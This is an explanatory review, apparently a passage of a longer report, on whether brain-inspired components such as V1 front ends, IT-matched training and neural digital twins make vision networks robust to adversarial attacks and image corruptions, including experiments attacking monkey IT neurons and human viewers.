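Dapello and colleagues trained six altered versions from scratch to find out which parts of the front end mattered. The table shows how each differs from the full version, in percentage points.

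| Alteration | Clean | White-box attacks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter properties drawn uniformly instead of from V1 data | −0.5 | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| No high-frequency filters | −4.7 | −3.8 | +1.9 |
| No low-frequency filters | +0.1 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| No complex cells | +0.8 | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| No simple cells | −2.1 | −2.0 | −4.8 |
| No noise | +2.6 | −30.6 | +1.5 |

Noise accounts for most of the gain in white-box robustness. Without it, the network kept about 20.5% accuracy under attack, only four points more than a plain ResNet-50. In explaining the decision to accept the paper, the NeurIPS meta-reviewer also credited noise with the greatest benefit and called the improvement on distorted images marginal.

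But when Dapello and colleagues added the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, they got less than half of the full front end's improvement, averaged over attacks and corruptions. Together, the noise and the V1 filters improve robustness by more than the sum of their separate effects. The number of filters doesn't explain the robustness, since versions with 64 or 128 channels resisted attacks better than the standard version with 512.

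These results weaken the project's original idea that resembling V1 makes a network more robust. The front end predicts V1 responses about equally well with and without noise, yet the two versions' accuracy under attack differs by 30 points. Resemblance to V1, as Dapello and colleagues measured it, therefore can't explain most of the difference. They acknowledge that the relationship between resemblance and robustness is far from resolved.

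### Noise and obfuscated gradients

A defence that relies on noise is suspect, because noise can defeat an attack without making the network more robust. If the network adds fresh noise every time it runs, each gradient that PGD computes is correct only for that draw of the noise. The next step uses a different draw and may partly undo the previous one. The attack then fails even though a damaging perturbation exists within the size limit, and a better attacker could find it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and broke several published defences.

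The V1 front end shows how this can happen. Write a unit's noisy response as $r + \sqrt{r}\,z$, where $r$ is the response without noise and $z$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The gradient with respect to $r$ is

$$1 + \frac{z}{2\sqrt{r}}$$

For a typical response of 0.324, this is negative whenever $z$ is below about −1.14. That happens on roughly one draw in eight, and on those draws the gradient for that unit has the wrong sign.

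The standard remedy is to average the gradient over many draws of the noise. Dapello and colleagues averaged over ten at each PGD step, which cuts the random error in the gradient by a factor of about three. They also used continuous noise, because the discrete pulse counts of a true Poisson process would have blocked gradients entirely. Averaging lowered accuracy at the 1/255 limit from 36.4% to 30.3%, so the attack without averaging had overstated the network's robustness.

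They then checked whether the attack was still too weak. More PGD steps did more damage, and large enough perturbations brought accuracy to zero, as they should if the gradients carry useful information. On 500 sampled images, the best combination of step size and 128 draws lowered accuracy at 1/255 from about 29% to 26.0%, compared with 0.8% for the plain ResNet-50. In a separate test, raising the number of steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy by only another half a point.

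The strongest evidence came from training the network with the noise on, then switching it off during both the attack and the test. This made the gradients exact, but more than half of the gain in robustness remained. A different white-box attack on this version, which searches along the boundary between labels, gave nearly the same results as PGD. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the later layers learn when they train on noisy V1 responses. It is less clear why they learn it, since the network trained on noisy pictures in the comparison above hardly resisted attacks at all.

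One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that robustness claims in dozens of papers had turned out to be wrong. After seeing the extra tests, the reviewer supported acceptance but remained somewhat sceptical, partly because nobody had explained why the front end should work.

### The wavelet comparison

In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) asked whether a generic mathematical transform could replace the measured V1 filters. They used the wavelet scattering transform, which filters a picture with small wave-like patterns at several scales and angles, takes the absolute value of each response, and averages the results over a neighbourhood. It also filters the unaveraged values again to recover some of the detail that averaging removes. None of these steps uses data from an animal. Su and Kempe added Gaussian noise of uniform strength to the transform's output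 and tuned only that strength.

They used CIFAR-10 and a small network with three convolutional layers, and replaced the first layer with either the V1 front end or the scattering transform. They attacked the networks using 20-step PGD with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and gradients averaged over ten draws of the noise. They also ran the version of AutoAttack meant for networks with random components.

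| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end with V1-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| Scattering transform, noise of 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Scattering transform, noise of 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Under PGD, the V1 front end was no more accurate than a classifier that gives every picture the same label, which would score 10%. The scattering transform was more than twice as accurate as the V1 front end, but less accurate than adversarial training.

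The AutoAttack scores, which seem to reverse this order and put both scattering networks well ahead of adversarial training, shouldn't be taken at face value. AutoAttack includes improved forms of PGD, so it should lower scores at least as much as PGD does, and it did for the adversarially trained network. But all three noisy networks scored much higher under AutoAttack than under plain PGD. The most likely explanation is that AutoAttack missed perturbations that PGD had found, which is what obfuscated gradients would produce. An attacker can choose whichever method works best, so the fairest comparison uses each network's lowest score. By that measure, adversarial training scored 26.2%, the best scattering network 24.8% and the V1 front end 9.5%. A stronger attack on the noisy networks might lower their scores further.

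Su and Kempe attribute the V1 front end's better results in 2020 to weak attacks. This is largely right, since the 2020 experiment used L-infinity limits 8 and 32 times smaller than theirs. But the experiments also used different datasets. An ImageNet picture has about 49 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 picture, and small changes add up across those values, so an attack with the same limit usually does more damage on ImageNet.

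The V1 front end may also have done worse in the wavelet comparison because its filters were at the wrong scale for the images. Su and Kempe report using the block's default settings. If those included the 8-degree field of view, a 32-pixel-wide image would have only 4 pixels per degree and could not represent more than 2 cycles per degree. Many of the V1 filters are tuned to finer stripes than that. Rescaling the filters first would make the comparison fairer.

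The two front ends are also more alike than the paper's title suggests. The wavelets usually used for scattering are closely related to Gabor functions, and taking the size of a response is almost the same operation that a complex cell performs. In effect, Su and Kempe kept filters tuned to different angles and scales but arranged them in a regular grid instead of copying the mix found in monkeys. They also added averaging, which suppresses fine detail much as a blur layer does.

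Both front ends needed noise to resist PGD attacks. Without it, the scattering network's accuracy was 76.4% on clean pictures but 0.04% under PGD, and the V1 network's accuracy under PGD fell to 0.9%. Adding noise after a layer of fixed random filters did not help against PGD. In both studies, then, robustness needed noise and suitable filters, but the results differ on which filters work best.

### Does the mix of filters have to match V1?

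Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*. They built two versions of the V1 front end for a ResNet-18, one with filter properties drawn from measurements of V1 and the other with properties drawn uniformly from the same range. They removed the noise from both, trained four copies of each on Tiny ImageNet, and tested them on 15 kinds of corruption.

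Average accuracy across the corruptions was 22.1% for a plain ResNet-18, 23.9% with the V1 mix and 21.8% with the uniform mix. The V1 mix beat the uniform mix on every kind of corruption. Gabor filters therefore did not help by themselves, and the entire gain of 1.8 percentage points over the plain network came from using the measured mix.

In V1, the size of a neuron's receptive field, the patch of the scene it responds to, is related to the frequency it prefers. The V1 mix preserves this relation, so it contains almost no filters that combine very fine stripes with a very small field, while the uniform mix contains many. Barbulescu and colleagues estimated the influence of each group of filters by multiplying the number of filters, their average response and the average weight the next layer gave them. Filters with fine stripes and small fields had the most influence in the uniform version,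 but in the V1 version the influence shifted to filters with larger fields and somewhat coarser stripes. Both versions had similar numbers of high-frequency filters, and the V1 version was slightly better on clean pictures, so Barbulescu and colleagues reject the explanation that it simply blurs its input.

These results are compatible with the wavelet comparison. Of the two studies, only Barbulescu and colleagues tested corruptions, and only Su and Kempe ran attacks. The 2020 experiment with altered front ends fits both. Replacing V1's mix of filters with a uniform one lowered the score on corruptions by 1.1 points and made no clear difference under attack. Matching V1's mix therefore seems to help a little with corruptions and has no demonstrated value against attacks.

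"Necessary" is too strong a word, even for corruptions, because the experiment compared the V1 mix with only one alternative. A scattering transform or a learned set of large filters might have done as well. In the 2020 comparison, training on noise and redrawn pictures without a V1 model gained nearly 14 points on ImageNet-C.

### Combined V1 models and an added retina

Later work has concentrated on image corruptions. In *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) found that different versions of the front end suit different kinds of corruption. They trained eight versions on Tiny ImageNet, each followed by a ResNet-18. Some had only low-, medium- or high-frequency filters, some had only simple or only complex cells, and some had less noise or none. None of the eight beat a plain ResNet-18 on all four categories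 of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital effects).

Averaging the outputs of all eight networks raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by 38% relative to the plain network, without lowering clean accuracy. A relative gain of that size would take a network from 22% of corrupted pictures right to about 30%. Groups of networks usually do better than single ones, so Baidya and colleagues also tested a group of eight standard V1 networks and a group of eight plain networks. Within each of these groups, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The group with varied V1 models beat both in every category, so some of its advantage came from that variety.

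Running eight networks also takes about eight times as much computation. Baidya and colleagues therefore used distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, to compress the group into a single network. This worked only for a network with a V1 front end and no noise, which was 13% better than a plain ResNet-18 on corruptions. A plain network and a V1 network with noise hardly improved. Because noise mattered most against attacks, the distilled network would probably have little resistance to them, though Baidya and colleagues did not test this.

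*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) added a fixed block that models the stages before V1, which are the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain. The block first adjusts each point of the picture for the average brightness around it, then applies filters that compare a small central spot with its surroundings. Some of these filters compare opposing colours, such as red and green. One channel, modelled on cells that are especially sensitive to contrast, also divides its response by the local contrast.

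They tested this block alone, the V1 front end alone, and the two in sequence. The figures below are relative gains over the plain network on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images.

| Front end | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 only | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina and relay only | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Retina and relay, then V1 | 18.1% | 20.7% |

The combined front end reduced clean accuracy by a relative 3% to 4%. The earlier stages helped more than V1 did, especially in VGG16, where the V1 front end helped little on its own. This may be because adjusting for local brightness and contrast counteracts fog and low contrast, two of the conditions in which the original V1 front end did worst. Piper and colleagues did not test the parts of their block separately, so this is a guess.

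They also did not test these networks against attacks, and they leave neural noise to future work. The evidence that a V1 front end resists attacks therefore still comes mainly from the 2020 experiments, which used very small perturbations. V1 may not be the best area to copy for this purpose, since Shao and colleagues got more robustness from later visual areas.

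## Matching the monkey's object-recognition area, and whether brains are robust

Earlier research had found that activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which is closer than V1 to a viewer's decision, very accurately predicts primates' performance at recognising objects. *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested whether making a network's late layer more IT-like would lead it to make more human-like mistakes and better resist attacks.

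### Matching a network to monkey IT

The researchers recorded from electrodes implanted in the IT of six rhesus macaques. They used data from three of the animals for training and data from the other three to check that a network had come to resemble IT in general, rather than the peculiarities of a few animals. The training data covered 188 IT neurons and 2,880 images, which showed computer-rendered objects on unrelated backgrounds. The network was CORnet-S, which has a layer designed to correspond to IT.

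To compare that layer with the recordings, Dapello and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ be a table of the network's responses, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ be the same kind of table for the neurons. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version of CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

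where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the units and neurons vary together across pictures. The bottom scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. For one unit and one neuron, CKA is simply their squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 gives a CKA of 0.81.

For larger groups, CKA measures how closely the network's similarity matrix for the pictures matches the brain's. Like the 2019 mouse loss, it needs no fitted weights, but it scores the whole matrix instead of each pair of pictures. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) gives some support for this choice. Linear CKA was good at telling trained networks from untrained ones and agreed well with measures of behaviour, while the usual neuroscience method, predicting responses from weighted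 sums of units, agreed only moderately. But standard estimates of CKA are biased when researchers record only a small part of a neural population, however many pictures they show, and 188 neurons are a tiny part of IT.

Dapello and colleagues added a CKA loss to the ordinary classification loss and adjusted the whole network. They trained 30 networks, using six balances between the two losses and five random starts for each. The resulting networks varied in how similar they were to IT.

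Dapello and colleagues also compared the networks' mistakes with people's, picture by picture. Two classifiers can both get 80% of pictures right but fail on different ones, so accuracy alone can't show whether a network finds the same pictures hard as a person does. They report a strong correlation between how similar a network was to IT and how human-like its pattern of errors was. Networks more similar to IT were also more robust to adversarial attacks. Both improvements held for new pictures of the kind used in training and for photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, but not for kinds of object missing from the IT training data.

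That last result is a serious limitation, because a better inductive bias should help with objects in general. The mouse penalty did improve robustness on pictures that no mouse had seen. The difference may be because the mouse penalty acted on early and middle layers, whose features are used for every category, while a late layer represents particular kinds of object. If so, a network matched to IT would need recordings for each kind of object it has to recognise. Dapello and colleagues call for larger neural datasets.

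The attacks were also very weak. They used PGD with an L-infinity limit of 1/1020, the same as the weakest attacks on the V1 front end. The table compares this limit with two that are common in robustness benchmarks. To allow comparison with the brain experiments below, the last column gives the L2 distance if the attacker changes every value of a 224-by-224 colour picture by the full limit.

| L-infinity limit | Typical use | Largest L2 distance |
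|---|---|---|
| 1/1020 (about 0.001) | Networks matched to IT | 0.38 |
| 4/255 (about 0.016) | ImageNet benchmarks | 6.1 |
| 8/255 (about 0.031) | CIFAR-10 benchmarks | 12.2 |

The benchmark limits are 16 and 32 times larger than 1/1020. A network could do much better than its baseline at 1/1020 and still fail completely at 4/255, as the V1 front end nearly did. The IT result therefore shows that brain data can improve robustness, but not that the resulting networks could compete with adversarially trained ones.

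Another problem with the method is that its loss compares responses to 2,880 different pictures, whereas robustness depends on how responses change when a picture is altered slightly. Two systems can agree on all the pictures and still react very differently to a slight change in one of them. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) found that many networks scored highly at predicting brain responses, yet perturbations too small to see changed their predictions drastically.

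*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared more than a hundred vision models on 105 benchmarks, including measures of similarity to brains and to human behaviour, and tested the models' robustness with AutoAttack. Average similarity was only weakly correlated with robustness, but some individual benchmarks predicted it well, particularly those that measure whether a model is selective for texture or shape. General resemblance to the brain is thus a poor guide to robustness, although the results don't rule out a benefit from training on the right recordings.

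### Attacking neurons in IT

All of this work assumes that IT withstands adversarial perturbations. Nobody had checked, because a white-box attack needs gradients, which a brain doesn't supply. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, found a way to test this without gradients from the brain. Dapello and James DiCarlo worked on both this study and the IT-matching study.

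They built a stand-in for the monkey's neurons and attacked that. The stand-in was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, plus a set of weights that converted its activity into predictions for 21 recording sites in IT. Each site was an electrode that could pick up several neurons at once. The experiment then repeated a cycle over six days:

1. For each site, PGD searched for small changes to a picture that would raise or lower the predicted response as much as possible.
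2. A monkey kept its gaze fixed while the original and altered pictures appeared in random order, each for 100 milliseconds and followed by a grey screen.
3. The researchers counted electrical pulses from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared.
4. They retrained the stand-in on the new responses, which made the next day's attacks more accurate.

Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest perturbations on the real neurons grew 2.7-fold. The attacks also changed the neurons' responses much more than random noise or blending in a little of another picture did. Earlier experiments had relied on image changes not aimed at a particular neuron, which may explain why neuroscientists thought IT was insensitive to changes this small.

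Guo and colleagues measured the sensitivity of site $i$ to changes of L2 size $\epsilon$ as

$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \left|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\right|\right]$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the site's response to picture $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to many unaltered pictures. If $\sigma_i$ is 40 pulses per second and an attack shifts the response by 20, the sensitivity is 0.5. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ makes the site comparable with artificial units, whose activity has no natural scale.

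IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in the layer before the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the usual belief that brains are more robust, but slightly more sensitive than units in two networks with adversarial training. The comparison favoured the monkey. The attacks on its neurons relied on an imperfect stand-in, while those on the artificial units used exact gradients and 100 restarts, so a better attack on IT could only make the neurons look more fragile.

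Every site was vulnerable, and small changes to most starting pictures were enough for the attacks to work. Many IT neurons respond more to some kinds of object than others, and neuroscientists have long used these preferences to describe them. The attacks could reverse a site's preferences. The researchers altered pictures from each site's least preferred category to raise its response. On average, an L2 distance of 4.0 was enough to match the response to its preferred category. At a distance of 10, the altered pictures drove the sites to 310 pulses per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. Yet the altered pictures usually didn't look like they belonged to those categories.

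People could hardly see the smallest changes. In an online test, 50 volunteers saw two pictures for 100 milliseconds each and judged whether they were identical. With perturbations of L2 size 1, they were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They scored 97.4% on obvious pairs, so they were paying attention. The attacks on networks matched to IT used even smaller perturbations, with a maximum L2 size below 0.5.

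These numbers come from 21 sites, and a sensitive unit does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer. Still, the study removes the simplest reason to expect IT data to make networks very robust. If a network copied the sensitivity of individual IT neurons perfectly, its units would be about as robust as those adversarial training already produces. Any larger benefit would have to come from how the neurons work together or how the rest of the brain uses them.

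### Adversarial images and human viewers

Guo and colleagues suggested two explanations for why primate vision seems so stable even though its neurons are not. Either something corrects the neurons' errors, or vision is less robust than people assume. Experiments on human viewers provide evidence about the second explanation.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made perturbations that fooled many different networks, reasoning that these might also fool people. They modified the networks' input to imitate the first stages of human vision. Viewers saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a mask, and had to choose between two labels. They chose wrongly more often with these perturbations than with the same perturbations turned upside down, so poorer picture quality alone did not explain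 the errors.

This is good evidence that people and networks share some weaknesses, but the perturbations were large. The L-infinity limit was 32/255, which Guo and colleagues convert to an L2 distance of 48.7. They cite work by Tramèr and colleagues showing that an L2 distance above 20 is enough to change a person's answer by pasting the target object into the picture. We therefore can't conclude much from the experiment about changes that people barely notice.

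Researchers also disagree about whether people understand the mistakes that networks make. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give to an adversarial image, even one that looked like television static. But in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers found that agreement with the machine varied widely between people and pictures, and that much of it came from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of pictures and answer options. Even when people can guess what a machine would call a strange picture, they may not see it that way themselves.

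In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used much smaller changes and gave viewers unlimited time. People saw two altered versions of the same picture and answered questions such as which one looked more like a cat. They chose the version altered toward "cat" more often than the 50% expected from guessing, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2/255. On a 224-by-224 picture, that is an L2 distance of at most 3.0, well inside the range that affected IT neurons. But the question forced people to choose, so the result could reflect a very slight preference. Someone who picks the more cat-like of two vases still sees two vases, whereas a network attacked at this strength may confidently report a cat.

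The strongest challenge to the idea that human perception is robust comes from adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv and colleagues asked people to categorise pictures altered by small amounts in L2 distance. Perturbations from ordinary networks had little effect, but those from adversarially trained networks strongly changed what people reported seeing and could steer them toward a category chosen in advance. Gaziv and colleagues call these nearby points, where a person's perception changes category, "wormholes". They regard their estimate of human sensitivity as a lower bound because their networks only approximate human vision.

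A change with a small L2 distance can still be visible, however, and changes generated with adversarially trained networks seem to alter meaningful features. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences in model-brain alignment*, which recorded from monkey IT, found that pictures generated with such a network strengthened the outlines of objects, including face-like curves, while those from an ordinary network mostly changed textures. The first kind also controlled the neurons' firing much more precisely. Some of the pictures that changed people's answers may therefore have contained faint but real evidence for the new category.

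This makes it hard to say when a person has been fooled. A classifier's label is correct if it matches what a person would say. If a perturbation changes the person's answer too, researchers need another standard, such as the object in the original photograph or the answer people give after a long look. By the first standard, human vision is less robust than people assume when they argue for copying the brain. The second standard is more relevant to safety, since a driver who briefly misreads a shape and then corrects the mistake may still drive safely.

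### Can fragile neurons support stable perception?

Guo and colleagues' other explanation is that the brain corrects the errors of individual neurons. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, argue that there is no paradox, because the findings are puzzling only if a few specialised neurons in IT determine which category an animal sees. If the monkey still recognised the pictures correctly, as Lonnqvist and colleagues assume, then the category must depend on activity spread over many neurons. They add that robust individual neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

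A simple calculation shows how a population could help. Suppose a later brain area averages the responses of $N$ neurons, each of which changes by at most $g\epsilon$ under a small perturbation of L2 size $\epsilon$. If the neurons are sensitive to unrelated changes in the picture, the most that an attacker can change the average is

$$\frac{g\epsilon}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 100 neurons, the average is ten times more stable than any one of them. It can still distinguish objects if a real difference between categories shifts all the neurons' responses together. But if a small perturbation also shifts them all in the same way, the average may move by the full $g\epsilon$, no matter how many neurons are added.

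Having many units doesn't by itself make a network robust. An ordinary ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in its last layer before the output, and attackers can still change its answer with tiny perturbations. The population argument therefore needs evidence that IT neurons have sufficiently different weaknesses, or that the brain combines their responses in an unusually stable way. Guo and colleagues attacked each site separately, so we can't tell from their results whether either is true.

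Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that if the brain represents objects through large populations of neurons, small samples may miss much of what makes perception stable. This also affects the IT-matching experiment. They recommend larger recordings and more emphasis on whether models behave like people. One strength of the study by Dapello and colleagues is that it did measure behaviour.

Longer viewing might also protect perception, because eye movements and signals from later brain areas back to earlier ones can correct a first impression. Guo and colleagues' experiment largely excluded both kinds of correction, because the monkey held its gaze still and each picture disappeared after 100 milliseconds. Veerabadran and colleagues found a bias even with unlimited viewing time, which suggests that looking longer doesn't remove every effect of a perturbation, though it may still be enough for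 people to identify the object correctly.

To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to record hundreds or thousands of IT neurons at once while a monkey reports what it sees. They would fit a decoder, a model that predicts the object's category from the combined activity of the recorded neurons. They would then design one set of image perturbations to disrupt the responses of single neurons and another to cause errors in the decoder. They would show each picture both briefly with a mask and for long enough that the monkey could look at it several times.

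If the neural population protects perception, attacks on single neurons should change those neurons' responses but not the decoder's output or the monkey's choice, and attacks on the decoder should need much larger perturbations. If feedback or eye movements protect it, the early population response should indicate the wrong object and later activity should correct it, with more mistakes when a mask interrupts this correction. If none of these protects perception, the monkey should make mistakes at about the same perturbation sizes as a network with adversarial training.

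As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have combined these measurements. The closest attempt that Guo and colleagues cite is a 2020 study by Yuan and colleagues, which targeted both neurons and behaviour in primates. Its perturbations were clearly visible, with L2 sizes of 21.4 to 43. Gaziv and colleagues tested smaller perturbations on people but did not record their neurons.

The answer would change what engineers should copy. If the population of neurons provides the protection, much larger recordings would be more useful, perhaps including responses to perturbed pictures. If the protection comes from feedback or repeated looks, engineers would need a network that revises its first answer. Training with a loss based on one brief response to each picture might never teach it to do that.

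## Digital twins of the visual system

A sensory digital twin is a network that predicts how recorded neurons respond to any stimulus. Researchers build one by fitting a network to recordings from an animal watching pictures or videos, and they can then run experiments on the network instead of the animal. Li and colleagues used a small twin in 2019 to clean up their mouse recordings. Newer twins cover tens of thousands of neurons in several visual areas. Twins appeal to safety researchers because they can predict responses to millions of pictures, including adversarial ones, far more than a monkey will look at in a day.

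*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensory twins from two more ambitious projects. A sensory twin only has to predict the neurons' responses correctly, and its internal steps may be quite different from the brain's. An embodied twin would also simulate the animal's body and surroundings, while a biophysically detailed model would simulate individual cells and their connections.

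### From video to predicted activity

Most twins have a core and a readout. The core is a large network that all the neurons share. It turns the stimulus into features, such as an edge moving in a certain direction at a certain place. The readout is a small set of weights for each neuron that turns these features into predicted activity. The division works because neurons in the visual cortex have a lot in common. Thousands of them may depend on the same edge detectors but combine them differently.

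Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, added two modules that account for the mouse's behavior. One uses the position of the pupil to estimate which part of the screen each part of the retina is facing. The other uses the mouse's running speed, its pupil size and how quickly that size is changing, which are all related to alertness. Without this information, the effects of eye movements and running on neural activity would appear as noise. Removing the eye-position module lowered accuracy by 2.3%, and removing the other lowered it by 2.8%.

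The core applies small filters across both space and time, then passes the result to a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier frames. The readout gives each neuron a position in the visual field, 512 weights and a constant. To predict the neuron's activity $r$, the twin takes the core's 512 features at that position and calculates

$$r = \exp(h \cdot w + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of features, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ the constant. The exponential keeps the prediction positive, since a neuron can't fire a negative number of times.

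Training adjusts all four modules together to reduce the Poisson loss, added up over neurons and moments in time:

$$\sum (r - y\log r)$$

Here $y$ is the recorded activity, and each term is smallest when $r$ equals $y$. The loss penalises an error of a given size less when activity is high, which suits neurons because their responses vary more when they are strong. Predicting 2 when the neuron's activity was 1 adds 0.31 to the loss, but predicting 11 when it was 10 adds only 0.05. Squared error would penalise both mistakes equally. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the Poisson loss gave 9.6% better accuracy than squared error.

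### How a twin could make AI safer

The most direct approach would be to use the twin's core as a vision network. If animal vision is robust and the core has learned to process images as the animal does, the core may be robust too. Engineers could attach a classifier to it and train only the classifier.

A twin could also provide cleaner targets for neural regularization than raw recordings do, as small twins already did in the mouse and monkey V1 experiments. It can provide targets for images that no animal has seen.

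Or researchers could run experiments on the twin. They can measure every unit, remove parts and test more stimuli than any animal would tolerate. Andreas Tolias, the mouse study's senior author, made this argument when Stanford (2025) announced the results. Researchers can also design a stimulus on the twin and then show it to the animal to check the prediction. Guo and colleagues designed adversarial images for monkey neurons in much this way.

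A digital twin has to be robust itself to be worth copying, while one used to supply training targets mainly has to be accurate. A twin is useful as a laboratory only if its internal steps resemble the brain's, which is the hardest of these properties to check.

### One core for many mice

Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice. They trained a core on eight of the mice, using more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos from about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. They then froze this core and fitted only the other modules to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of video from each. For comparison, they trained a complete twin from scratch for each new mouse on the same data.

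The twins were scored by normalised correlation, which is the correlation between a neuron's predicted and recorded responses divided by the correlation a perfect model could reach. Even a perfect model would fall short of 1, because a neuron's responses vary between showings of the same stimulus. If the correlation is 0.52 and a perfect model could reach 0.80, the score is 0.65.

For every mouse, twins with the pretrained core needed less than 30 minutes of training video to reach a median score of 0.65 on new natural videos. Twins trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes.

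Wang and colleagues also tested five kinds of stimulus left out of training: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of randomly placed moving dots. The pretrained core improved predictions for all five. For the striped patches, it needed 16 minutes of natural video from a new mouse to pass a median score of 0.55, while twins trained from scratch needed more than an hour. Mineault and colleagues put the time for twins trained from scratch at 76 minutes, the largest amount of training video in the experiment.

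The twins also reproduced standard measurements of individual neurons. For the neurons most selective for the angle of an edge, the angle that produced the strongest response in the twin typically differed by only 4 degrees from the angle measured in the mouse.

This is good evidence that a core can capture something general about mouse vision, since it worked for new animals and for artificial patterns that look nothing like natural video. But the scores leave plenty of room for improvement. Squaring the normalised correlation gives roughly the largest share of a neuron's repeatable response that the twin could account for, which is about 42% for a score of 0.65 and 30% for 0.55. None of the new stimuli were adversarial, meaning designed to find the inputs on which the twin does worst.

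### How much recording a twin needs

Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies to estimate how quickly twins improve with more data. They measured accuracy by the fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE), which is how much of a neuron's repeatable response a model predicts. They found that it followed an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{FEVE} = \sigma(a\log t + c)$$

Here $t$ is the total recording time, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $a$ sets how quickly accuracy rises, and $c$ shifts the curve toward shorter or longer recordings. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, each doubling of the recording time adds the same amount inside the brackets. Once accuracy is above 50%, each doubling improves it by less than the one before.

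By extending these curves, Mineault and colleagues projected how much recording it would take to reach an FEVE of 80%:

| Area | Projected recording time |
|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | About 3 hours |
| Mouse V1 | About 8 hours |
| Macaque V4 | About 26 hours |

A single session with Neuropixels, a widely used electrode probe, lasts three to four hours at most. One session could therefore provide enough data for a twin of macaque V1, but V4 would need permanent implants or a way to combine recordings from several days. The studies prepared their data differently, and nearly all of them used still photographs. They also tested their twins on stimuli similar to the training stimuli, so the projections are a best case. A twin that reached 80% on ordinary photographs could still do badly on adversarial images.

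These curves describe how well a twin predicts single neurons, which mostly depends on fitting their readouts. Learning a good core takes much more data. To separate the two, Mineault and colleagues simulated neurons whose responses depended partly on features that the core lacked. The results followed this formula:

$$\text{FEVE} = R^2_{\text{core}}\,\sigma(a\log t + b\log R^2_{\text{core}} + c)$$

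$R^2_{\text{core}}$ is the most that a readout from this core could explain with unlimited data. If the core captures 60% of what determines the neurons' responses, no amount of recording will raise accuracy above 60%. $R^2_{\text{core}}$ also appears inside the brackets because whatever the core misses behaves like extra noise and slows the fitting of the readout.

Mineault and colleagues then assumed that the core's limit follows a similar S-shaped curve, based on recording time multiplied by the number of neurons. They fitted the combined formula to mouse V1 results from Lurz and colleagues (2021). The slope $a$ was 1.13 for the readout but only 0.15 for the core. To go from 50% to 80% on such a curve, the number inside the brackets has to rise by about 1.39. If the logarithms are natural, that takes about 3.4 times as much data with the readout's slope and about 10,000 times as much with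 the core's. The second figure is far outside the range of the data, so it shouldn't be taken as a forecast, but the core clearly needs a far larger increase in data than the readout for the same gain.

The readout and the core have to learn very different things. A readout only learns how to weight existing features, which is close to an ordinary regression with a few hundred unknowns. The core has to find the features. For example, no weighted sum of pixel brightnesses can reproduce the responses of V1's complex cells, so the core has to learn a suitable nonlinear calculation from examples, and do this for every type of feature in the area.

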